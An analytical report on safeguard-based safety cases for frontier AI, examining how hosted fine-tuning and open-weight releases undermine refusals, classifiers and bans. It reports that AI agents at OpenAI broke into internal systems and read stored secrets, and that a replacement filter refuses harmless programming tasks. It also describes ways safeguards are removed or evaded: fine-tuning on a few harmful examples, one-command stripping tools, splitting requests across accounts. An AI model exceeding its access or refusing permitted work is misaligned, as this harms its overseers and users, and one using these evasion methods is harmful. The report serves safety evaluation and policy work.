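# Fine-tuning access, open weights and safety arguments that rest on safeguards

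## What is a safeguard-based safety argument?

A safeguard-based safety argument is a developer's case for offering an AI model that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The developer concedes that the model has this ability but claims that safeguards will keep people from using it. The main alternative is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not enable serious harm even without safeguards. The difference is especially important when a developer gives users more control over a model, because many safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

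### Models, systems and levels of access

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. The weights and the model's architecture are together enough to run and modify the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the model placed inside an application with a user interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the rest of the system, including its safety filters.

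Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and to decline dangerous requests. A business can fine-tune a model on its own examples to make it write in the company's house style or sort insurance claims.

What a user can do to a model depends on the access the developer grants. In a chat product, the user types messages and reads replies. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send prompts, often thousands at a time, but the customer still only submits inputs and receives outputs. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, and the developer uses them to train a modified copy of the model, which it runs on its own servers. The customer can therefore change the model's weights but never receives them. In an open-weight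 release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run, inspect and fine-tune the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. An access expansion is any step that lets users do more to a model than they could before.

Professional model testers often use another scale. Hurel and her co-authors describe black-box access (sending queries and seeing outputs), grey-box access (some view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (everything, including the weights). This scale mostly measures how much a tester can see, so it fits hosted fine-tuning badly. A fine-tuning customer may see no more of the model than an ordinary API customer does, but can still change its behavior.

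### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes the usual methods in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of its members' practices. A developer can collect examples of good refusals and train the model to imitate them. It can also have people, or another AI system following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. Some developers try to keep the model from learning about weapons or attack methods by removing such material from the training data. This also makes the model less useful for beneficial work, since much of what it would need to help with a pathogen is also what it needs to help with a vaccine.

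Both are weight-level safeguards, meaning the protection is in the model's weights. The developer adds it during training, and nobody has to operate it afterwards. A copy of the weights also includes the effects of refusal training, at least until someone modifies the copy.

System-level safeguards are protections that the model's host runs around the model. Input classifiers check what the user sends, and output classifiers check what the model is about to return. A classifier can be an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, or a smaller model trained only for that job, which can check an answer while the main model is still writing it and cut it off. A linear probe is a kind of classifier that needs less compute. It looks for patterns associated with harmful content in the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while working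 on a request). The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model. A probe runs outside the weights but depends on what is in them, so it can become less reliable when customers fine-tune the model.

A user can get past classifiers that judge one exchange at a time by splitting a dangerous task into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading the steps over several accounts. Usage monitoring partly addresses this. The host keeps logs, searches them for patterns that the real-time checks missed, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers, who judge ambiguous material better than software does but are slow and raise privacy concerns. The host can then block a response, end a session or, in severe cases, go to the police. It can also ban accounts. In the hypothetical deployment described in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against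 Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), the developer suspends an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Developers pair bans with identity checks because a banned user could otherwise quickly open a new account.

For a chat product, an API or hosted fine-tuning, the host is normally the developer or a cloud company working with it. After an open-weight release, the host is whoever downloaded the model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model may have good reasons to put classifiers around it, but a person who wants the model for an attack has no reason to do so.

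### The four parts of a safety case

Developers can argue for safety in a blog post or in a few lines of a model's documentation. A safety case is a more demanding form of argument, which industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The paper divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example of each for an imaginary model.

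| Part | What the developer must supply | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A description of the system, how people will reach it, and the conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API; an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff |
| Objectives | A statement of what "safe enough" means | The yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
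| Arguments | Claims that together imply the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried |
| Evidence | The facts behind the claims | Results of capability tests, consultations with experts, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the system on purpose to find its weaknesses) |

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics in other industries blame safety cases for false assurance.

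Access most directly affects the argument's scope. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to state whether users will get the weights or only an API, and which later changes, such as wider access, would call for an updated safety case. A developer who has shown that a model is safe behind an API would still have to show that releasing its weights is safe.

### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

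*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four types, and most later work on the subject uses its terms.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer publishes the weights. To support this claim, a red team lists the ways users might do serious harm with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans either. It fine-tunes the model to do these tasks as well as possible and shows that the model still fails. The developer also has to argue that the red team is roughly as resourceful as real attackers, and that nobody will improve the model enough to make it dangerous while it is in use.

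In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures in place. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes nearly the same claim more briefly, that the system is not capable of the harm "given existing safeguards". The reasoning is conservative because the developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model itself, will follow the most effective harmful strategy available to them, and must show that the measures defeat it.

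In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do great harm but claims that it will behave as intended. Clymer and colleagues list resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, as one of the intended behaviours. The evidence consists of tests over a wide range of situations, plus some reason to think the good behaviour will last. It is hard to show that it will last because users as a group may put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

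The last type of argument, deference, relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers that other AI systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need it only when AI has become too complex for people to judge directly, and it plays little part in arguments about misuse today.

Safeguard-based arguments do not fit into just one of these categories. Monitoring and access limits are control measures, while trained refusals look more like trustworthiness because they depend on how the model itself behaves. But Clymer and colleagues also count unlearning as control, even though it changes the weights to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's approach, groups refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions together in what it calls a mitigation-based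 control safety case. This grouping is closer to how developers argue in practice. However, a reader who sees only the word "control" cannot tell whether a protection is in the weights or on the developer's servers, which is the key distinction when access is expanded.

The framework in *Safety Cases* also requires the developer to justify its assumptions about the setting before analysing how the AI behaves. Its examples include the assumptions that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Safeguard-based arguments depend heavily on assumptions like these. An open-weight release makes the first one false by design, and every new fine-tuning customer makes the argument depend more on the second.

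### Why these arguments matter now

In 2024 a developer could often argue that a model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities, without relying on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use these inability arguments, but not for long, because models would eventually cross the capability thresholds that companies had set. In 2025 Shah and colleagues could still write that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help a bad actor cause severe harm. They added that inability arguments are no longer enough to justify deployment once a model reaches such a threshold.

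OpenAI publicly reached that point with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Saying "cannot rule out" is weaker than saying the model has the ability, but when the burden of proof is on the developer, it means the developer can no longer make an inability argument.

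By September 1 OpenAI had stopped hedging. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the browser component V8. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The published benchmark results come from a version with the access OpenAI gives for defensive security work, not the default configuration. This is the right order for a safeguard-based argument, in which the developer first measures what the model can do with safeguards relaxed and then argues separately that the safeguards will hold.

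OpenAI relied on that second step when it released the model on September 3. The safeguards it cites are trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse that gets past them. OpenAI also initially limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the refusals, so the other layers are still needed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as high risk. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but OpenAI has to monitor accounts to switch it on. All of these protections except the basic refusals require OpenAI to run the model itself.

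### The AI Security Institute's principles

The closest thing to a standard method for showing that such safeguards are good enough is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It has five steps. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve. For example, the rule "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. Ideally, the developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. Second, it lists its safeguards. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, preferably with outside testers involved. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

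For the second step, the Institute names three classes of safeguard. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people from reaching it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The Institute classifies safeguards by their function, so it counts trained refusals as a system safeguard because they act on people who already have access, even though they are also a weight-level safeguard. A developer considering fine-tuning or open weights has to classify the same safeguards again by where they are implemented.

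The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions options besides safeguards, including inability arguments and efforts to make society more resilient, such as hardening critical infrastructure against attack.

The principles address misuse through the access a developer provides, and they reasonably leave out security against model theft. Shah and colleagues treat the security of the weights as part of the defence against misuse, because a thief who has them can often remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. For a full safety case, a developer who follows all five of the Institute's steps therefore still needs a separate argument that nobody outside the company will get hold of the weights.

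## Which claims fail when customers can fine-tune the model or hold its weights?

In their 2025 example safety case, Clymer and colleagues write out every claim in a safeguard-based argument, which makes it easier to test. The case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that people can reach only through the developer's API. It is meant to cover only API safeguards, so a claim that fails in other settings is not a mistake in the case. But checking each claim shows which ones depend on the developer running every copy of the model.

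### What the developer claims

The hypothetical developer concedes that without safeguards the assistant would give meaningful help with at least one route to large-scale harm, but argues that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. The attackers are novices, individuals with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

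The assistant has the usual refusals, classifiers, identity checks and bans, plus two other important measures. First, the developer pays for reports of new jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Second, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, which Clymer and colleagues call vulnerability patching.

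To test the safeguards, the developer measures how long a user must spend getting past them to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Experts write a set of requests that covers the stages of an attack, and they don't show it to the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

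When a red-teamer would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. It doesn't ban them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

The safety case built on these measurements has three main claims:

- **C1:** The assistant can push risk above the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along the route the developer has studied.
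- **C2:** The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the deployment lasts.

### Do the tests still describe what attackers will face?

Expert judgement about the results of capability tests supports C1. The developer ran those tests on a version of the assistant trained to answer every request, but that version has only the skills the developer trained into it. A customer with fine-tuning access, or anyone who holds the weights, can add skills by training the model on specialist data, and this might open a second route to harm that the tests had ruled out. C1 could still be true in both settings, but the developer would need new tests on models fine-tuned for other routes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is hard to make when there are many routes to harm,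 because no set of requests then represents them all well.

For the route that the developer did study, the existing requests remain useful. Attackers want much the same information however they reach the model.

The developer also claims that the safeguards in the test were a conservative stand-in for those in real use (C2.2.1.3). For the API this is nearly trivial, since the two sets are the same except that patching can run more often during the test. With hosted fine-tuning the claim is seriously in question, because each customer has a different copy of the model, and some copies may refuse less than the one the red team attacked. The developer can update its classifiers for everybody at once, but customers' copies can miss later patches to the model itself. A copy made in March does not gain the refusals that the developer trained in April unless the developer trains that copy again.

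The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a fine-tuning API among the "closed" ways to share a model. The developer does keep the weights, but in a safety case the label can obscure the fact that customers no longer use the model the red team tested.

The claim about tested safeguards is false for open-weight models. Developers sometimes publish content filters with an open model, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that users can trivially disable them. A red team that attacks the model with its filters on is therefore testing a safeguard that a determined attacker will remove.

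Another claim (C2.2.1.4) requires the red team to be more competent on average than novice attackers, with comparable resources and strong incentives. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and excludes anyone with shares in the company. It also gives the team at least as much access to the model and its safeguards as attackers will have. A team that could only send prompts no longer meets this standard once the developer opens a fine-tuning service. A fairly simple remedy is to repeat the evaluation with red-teamers who know how to fine-tune and can use the service.

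The red team for an open release needs the weights and has to be as good as the best specialist who is likely to try removing the model's refusals. Being better than the average novice is no longer enough, because a novice can use a version that a specialist has already modified and posted.

The developer also claims that the model will behave in deployment as it did in testing (C2.2.1.5). One threat to this claim is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this threat because nobody who might poison the data would plausibly want to help novices. That is reasonable when the developer controls the training data, but a fine-tuning customer supplies training data as a normal part of the service and may be the attacker.

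The estimate of how much time attackers lose to bans (C2.2.2) holds up better under hosted fine-tuning. The identity checks are the same as before, so a new account takes just as long to get. A ban may even delay the customer more, since they lose the modified model along with the account. How often the host notices misuse, though, depends on whether the classifiers still work on modified models. With open weights there is no account to ban, so the claim is false.

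### Who would remove the safeguards?

C3 rests on the developer's commitment to its own procedures and on the judgement that no actor outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That judgement is plausible for an API. A jailbreak gets one user past a classifier but leaves it running for everyone else, and an outsider would have to break into the developer's servers to remove the classifier.

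With open weights, many people have both the motive and the ability to remove a model's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security firm 10a Labs, found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, whose safety behaviour somebody had deliberately removed. They were published between January 2024 and March 2026 and came from at least 1,055 producers. The work required some knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a programmer released Heretic, a tool that does it with a single command. Output then rose from about 89 models a month to about 338. Some of the demand is commercial. For example, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French developer Mistral.

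These counts are rough, because a language model sorted the repositories in a single pass and no human checked its accuracy. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries, and models that small are far less capable than the leading ones, so the counts are weak evidence about catastrophic harm. But C3 depends on nobody being willing and able to remove the safeguards, and the evidence is clear enough that some people are.

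Under hosted fine-tuning, the old evidence supports only part of C3. It still covers the classifiers, logs and bans, which customers cannot change, but customers can weaken the model's refusals. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, ten harmful examples and a few dollars were enough to do this to one commercial model. The developer would need new evidence that refusals survive fine-tuning, or an argument that does not rely on them.

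### Can the developer still correct a mistake?

The developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold (C2.1). It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

An episode from June 2026 suggests that a host can act this quickly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at 5:21 pm on June 12 Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass. The Decoder's *Anthropic's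 Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

The episode is good evidence that a host can correct a deployment within a month, but weaker evidence that a developer would choose to. The government forced the suspension, and Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

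Hosted fine-tuning leaves this ability intact, because every customer's copy runs on the developer's servers. An open release ends it.

The table combines these results and adds C2.3, the claim that estimated risk is below the threshold and will stay there. "False" means the claim is untrue under the new form of access, so further testing cannot establish it. "Needs new evidence" means the claim may be true, but the evidence gathered for the API does not establish it.

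| Claim | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| C1: only one route to harm matters | Needs new evidence: training on specialist data may open other routes | Needs new evidence, for the same reason |
| C2.1: the developer corrects the deployment within a month | Holds: the developer can shut down any copy | False: the developer cannot reach the copies |
| C2.2.1.2: the test requests match what attackers will ask | Holds | Holds |
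| C2.2.1.3: the tested safeguards match the real ones | Needs new evidence: refusals differ from copy to copy | False: attackers run the model without the filters |
| C2.2.1.4: the red team is at least a match for attackers | Needs new evidence: the team must be able to fine-tune | Needs new evidence: the team must hold the weights and match the best specialists |
| C2.2.1.5: the model behaves as it did in testing | Needs new evidence: customers supply training data | False: users can change the behaviour as they like |
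| C2.2.2: bans cost attackers time | Holds | False: there are no accounts |
| C2.3: risk is below the threshold and stays there | Needs new evidence: the developer must measure evasion cost again | False, unless safeguards in the weights survive tampering |
| C3: safeguards stay in place | Needs new evidence for refusals; holds for classifiers and bans | False |

C2.3 fails under open weights. If attackers can remove the safeguards, the risk returns to that of the unprotected assistant, which the developer conceded at the start is too high.

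*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists much the same problems without using a safety case. It warns that open-weight models can be modified in any way, used without oversight and spread irreversibly. The claims about tested safeguards and behaviour fail because the model can be modified, the claim about bans fails because the model can be used without oversight, and the promise to correct mistakes fails because the spread cannot be reversed.

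### The uplift model

A failed claim is only as serious as the extra harm it lets through. Clymer and colleagues estimate that harm with what they call an uplift model. Uplift is the increase in expected harm that comes from making the assistant available:

U = R_post − R_none

Here R_post is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant on offer, and R_none is the yearly risk with no assistant at all. Each risk is the number of attempts per year (a), times the damage from a successful attempt (D), times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Two curves determine that average. One, f(t), describes how many days attackers are willing to put in. The other, p(t), gives the chance of success for someone who has put in t days. So:

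R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, where it should use p_none. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper defines p_none for this purpose. Safeguards in this model can only delay an attacker, so p_post is never higher than p_pre, and an uplift calculated with the printed formula could never be positive.

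The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the total time the attacker spends getting past safeguards to have those r requests answered. In this model, safeguards only delay attackers. An attacker with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but gets them E(r) days later when there are safeguards, and some attackers will have given up by then.

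This is a simplification. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Open weights make two of these assumptions harder to defend. The first is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Someone who runs a model at home does not have to worry that the host will report them to the police, so more people may try. The second is that an assistant stripped of its safeguards behaves like the developer's own unprotected version. An attacker with the weights could train the model further and make it better at the task. The stripped model could also be less capable than the developer's version, since *Guardrails Under Test* reports that removing refusals sometimes degrades a model's performance.

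### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They show how the model works and are not an estimate of any real risk.

Suppose there are 50 attempts a year. An attacker has no chance of success until the assistant has answered 60 requests, and a 5% chance after that. Without safeguards, an attacker gets 2 answers a day and so needs 30 days to reach 60. With no assistant, 0.01 attacks succeed a year. The developer will accept an uplift of at most 0.1 successes a year. For simplicity, the example counts successful attacks and leaves out the damage from each.

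With these numbers, the integral becomes multiplication. The number of successes per year is 50 attempts, times the share of attackers who keep going long enough, times 5%.

| Situation | Time spent on safeguards | Length of an attempt | Attackers who last that long | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant; safeguards cost 3 days per request | 180 days | 210 days | 2% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
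| Each attacker removes the safeguards once | 5 days | 35 days | 38% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Attackers download a copy that someone else has stripped | None | 30 days | 40% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Uplift from the hosted assistant is well below the threshold of 0.1. In the other two situations, it is more than nine times the threshold. To stay within the threshold, the developer has to ensure that no more than 4.4% of attackers persist long enough to finish, and a one-off delay of five days doesn't deter nearly enough of them.

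The safeguards fail so badly because attackers now have to get past them only once, rather than on every request. At 3 days per request, an attack that needs more answers takes longer. An attack that needed 120 answers would take 420 days against the hosted assistant, but only 65 days for someone who had removed the safeguards.

Sharing a stripped copy matters more when few attackers can remove the safeguards themselves. The table shows only a small rise in successes from sharing, from 0.95 to 1.00, because its middle row assumes that every novice can do the removal. If only one attacker in ten had the skill and the other nine still needed 210 days, there would be about 0.14 successes a year, an uplift of 0.13, which is only slightly over the limit. If one of the skilled attackers then posted a stripped copy, successes would rise to 1.0, because that person's five days of work would serve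 everyone, including people who could never have done it themselves.

Garcia and colleagues show that this kind of sharing is routine. Other users repackaged each stripped model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on consumer hardware. They made about 1,800 such copies of one producer's 192 models. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models, and classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. Of the 1,643 applications, 30% use a single model family, Dolphin. The researchers attribute this mainly to convenience, because developers can install Dolphin with one command through Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally.

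Hosted models face a milder version of the same problem. A universal jailbreak works on any request and anyone can apply it, so an attacker only has to find it once and can then post it online. The problem is milder because developers can patch hosted models. Clymer and colleagues expect an attacker to get only a few answers from such a jailbreak before the next daily update trains the model to resist it. The attacker then has to find another, so the effort again grows with the number of requests.

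A developer that hosts fine-tuned models can do something similar by finding and deleting stripped copies. Suppose, in the invented example, that it catches each copy after two answers. The attacker would have to make 30 copies at 5 days each, and the whole attempt would take 180 days, not far short of the original 210. If the developer never catches the copy, the attempt takes 35 days. So the safety of hosted fine-tuning depends heavily on how quickly the host notices misuse. With open weights, nobody is in a position to notice misuse or delete the copy.

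### Why a released model cannot be corrected

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and then advance at the speed of someone using an unprotected assistant. Averaged over many runs, risk rises after launch and levels off, then climbs again when the jailbreak appears and settles at a higher level.

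In the example, risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards collapse, because attackers still need weeks or months of work once the jailbreak appears. A developer that responds within one month therefore has time to spare, even if it has no fix and must restrict access to the assistant.

The three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs. With the invented numbers above, there would be no delay. If every attacker heard of the jailbreak at once, those close to their sixtieth answer would go from one answer every three and a half days to two a day. Successes would immediately jump sevenfold, from a yearly rate of 0.05 to 0.35, which is over the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question. A host could at least respond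 faster.

After an open release, the developer cannot switch the model off, however quickly it responds. The safeguards fail when the first copy without them appears, and risk rises to the higher level and stays there. In the worked example, that means about one extra successful attack every year until the model is obsolete or society has better defences. A three-month delay would still give hospitals, software companies and governments some time to prepare, but it would not help the developer.

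The UK AI Security Institute suggests two partial measures: halting downloads, which can slow a model's spread, and replacing the model with a safer version so that people stop using the old one. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting platforms a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. They also note that the developer of an open model can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Attackers have good reason to keep the unfixed version.

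Three Hugging Face accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, so action against a few accounts could affect much of the supply. But one of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from the platform, and copies of the 936 models it had repackaged still circulate.

The release of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that a developer can no longer correct a model's safeguards for every user after publishing its weights. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service from July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. British and American government testers found that the hosted version's guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Until July 27, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model or added stronger filters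 for every user. Since then, it has been able to do so only for people who use its own service.

According to the article, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters make it too large for an individual to run at home, but this is a matter of logistics. One operator with enough hardware, in a country with permissive laws, could offer a version stripped of its safeguards to anyone with an account. In the uplift model, that operator would do the one-off work of removing the safeguards, and everyone else would get the resulting model.

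### Stolen weights

Even if a developer never releases a model's weights, they can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of an open release, possibly with none of the mitigations. A developer that plans to publish a model can remove dangerous material from the training data first, but one that plans to host it may leave that material in and rely on classifiers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those classifiers.

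Theft breaks the same claims as an open release, though not always in the same way. If the thieves keep the weights private, novices still face the hosted assistant and its safeguards, and the red team's measurements of how hard those safeguards are to evade still hold for them. The claim that fails is C1, because the danger now comes from a criminal group or a state, and the safety case covers only novices. If the thieves sell or leak the model, novices can get it too, and the result is the same as in the last row of the worked example.

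The developer may also not know that its weights have been stolen. Its promise to respond within a month depends on seeing risk rise, and it monitors risk by having red-teamers attack the hosted assistant. A theft would not change their results, so a developer that relies on C3 also needs separate monitoring for intrusions.

It is hard to argue that nobody is motivated to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a developer who claims its weights won't be stolen has to argue that nobody is capable of stealing them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect some of the necessary improvements, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years.

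C3's evidence also covers only actors outside the developer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Such secrets can include credentials, which at an AI company may give an intruder access to the weights. Evidence about outsiders therefore covers only part of the risk for a developer that tests capable agents on its own network.

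## What protection is left when customers fine-tune on the developer's servers?

Hosted fine-tuning leaves the developer's controls outside the model in place, but customers can train their copy of the model to stop refusing requests, sometimes without meaning to. The safety argument then depends on how much of the refusal behavior remains after fine-tuning and how much of the loss those outside controls can make up for.

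### Why a little training can undo refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the huge body of text it first trains on. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights.

The customer's training changes the same weights. In the most common form, the customer supplies requests (u) and the answers it wants (a), and the host looks for a change to the weights (Δθ) that makes those answers as likely as possible. Formally, it minimises

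−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights and p for the probability that the model gives answer aᵢ to request uᵢ. No term in this formula penalises the loss of refusals. If every example shows the model doing as it is told, training strengthens that tendency, and refusals survive only if they depend on weights that the training happens to leave alone.

There is some evidence about why safeguards so rarely survive fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, analysed how a model's weights move when it trains on examples of refusing. Most of the movement is along a few directions, and training on harmful examples moves the weights in nearly the opposite directions. A handful of harmful examples can therefore cancel the refusal training, which can be restored with a handful of safe ones.

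Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, strengthened and weakened a model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, one at a time and counted refusals. A few layers changed the count a great deal, but many hardly changed it. Strengthening some layers even made the model refuse less.

### How much refusal survives

The best-known measurements come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

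OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers to 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and 88.8% after OpenAI's own service had trained it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Ten examples raised the rate for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. Using a hundred made little further difference to either model.

Qi and colleagues also trained both models on ordinary datasets with no harmful content. Training on one of these, Alpaca, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate is higher here because it received different standing instructions. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its refusal training as it learns something else, or that practice at being helpful may work against caution. Refusals about malware, fraud and economic harm weakened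 more than most.

Those models are old, but newer ones are no more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three small open-weight models answered in *Safety at One Shot*, before and after different kinds of training.

| Model | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After database queries | After maths problems | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
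| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% |

The same researchers trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the database queries through OpenAI's service. It went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 12.4%. That looks milder than what happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the comparison is loose because the training data and scoring were different. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, also found that training on purely harmless data can weaken refusals.

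None of these figures comes from a leading model of late 2026, but they are consistent, and a developer claiming that its newest model is different would need to provide evidence. Until then, it is sensible to assume that customers can get a copy without refusals if they want one, and that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards even when they don't intend it to.

### Screening the training data

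The host sees the training data before training starts, so it can refuse to use it. Microsoft checks uploaded data automatically, rejects datasets that contain harmful content and tells the customer which types of harm it found.

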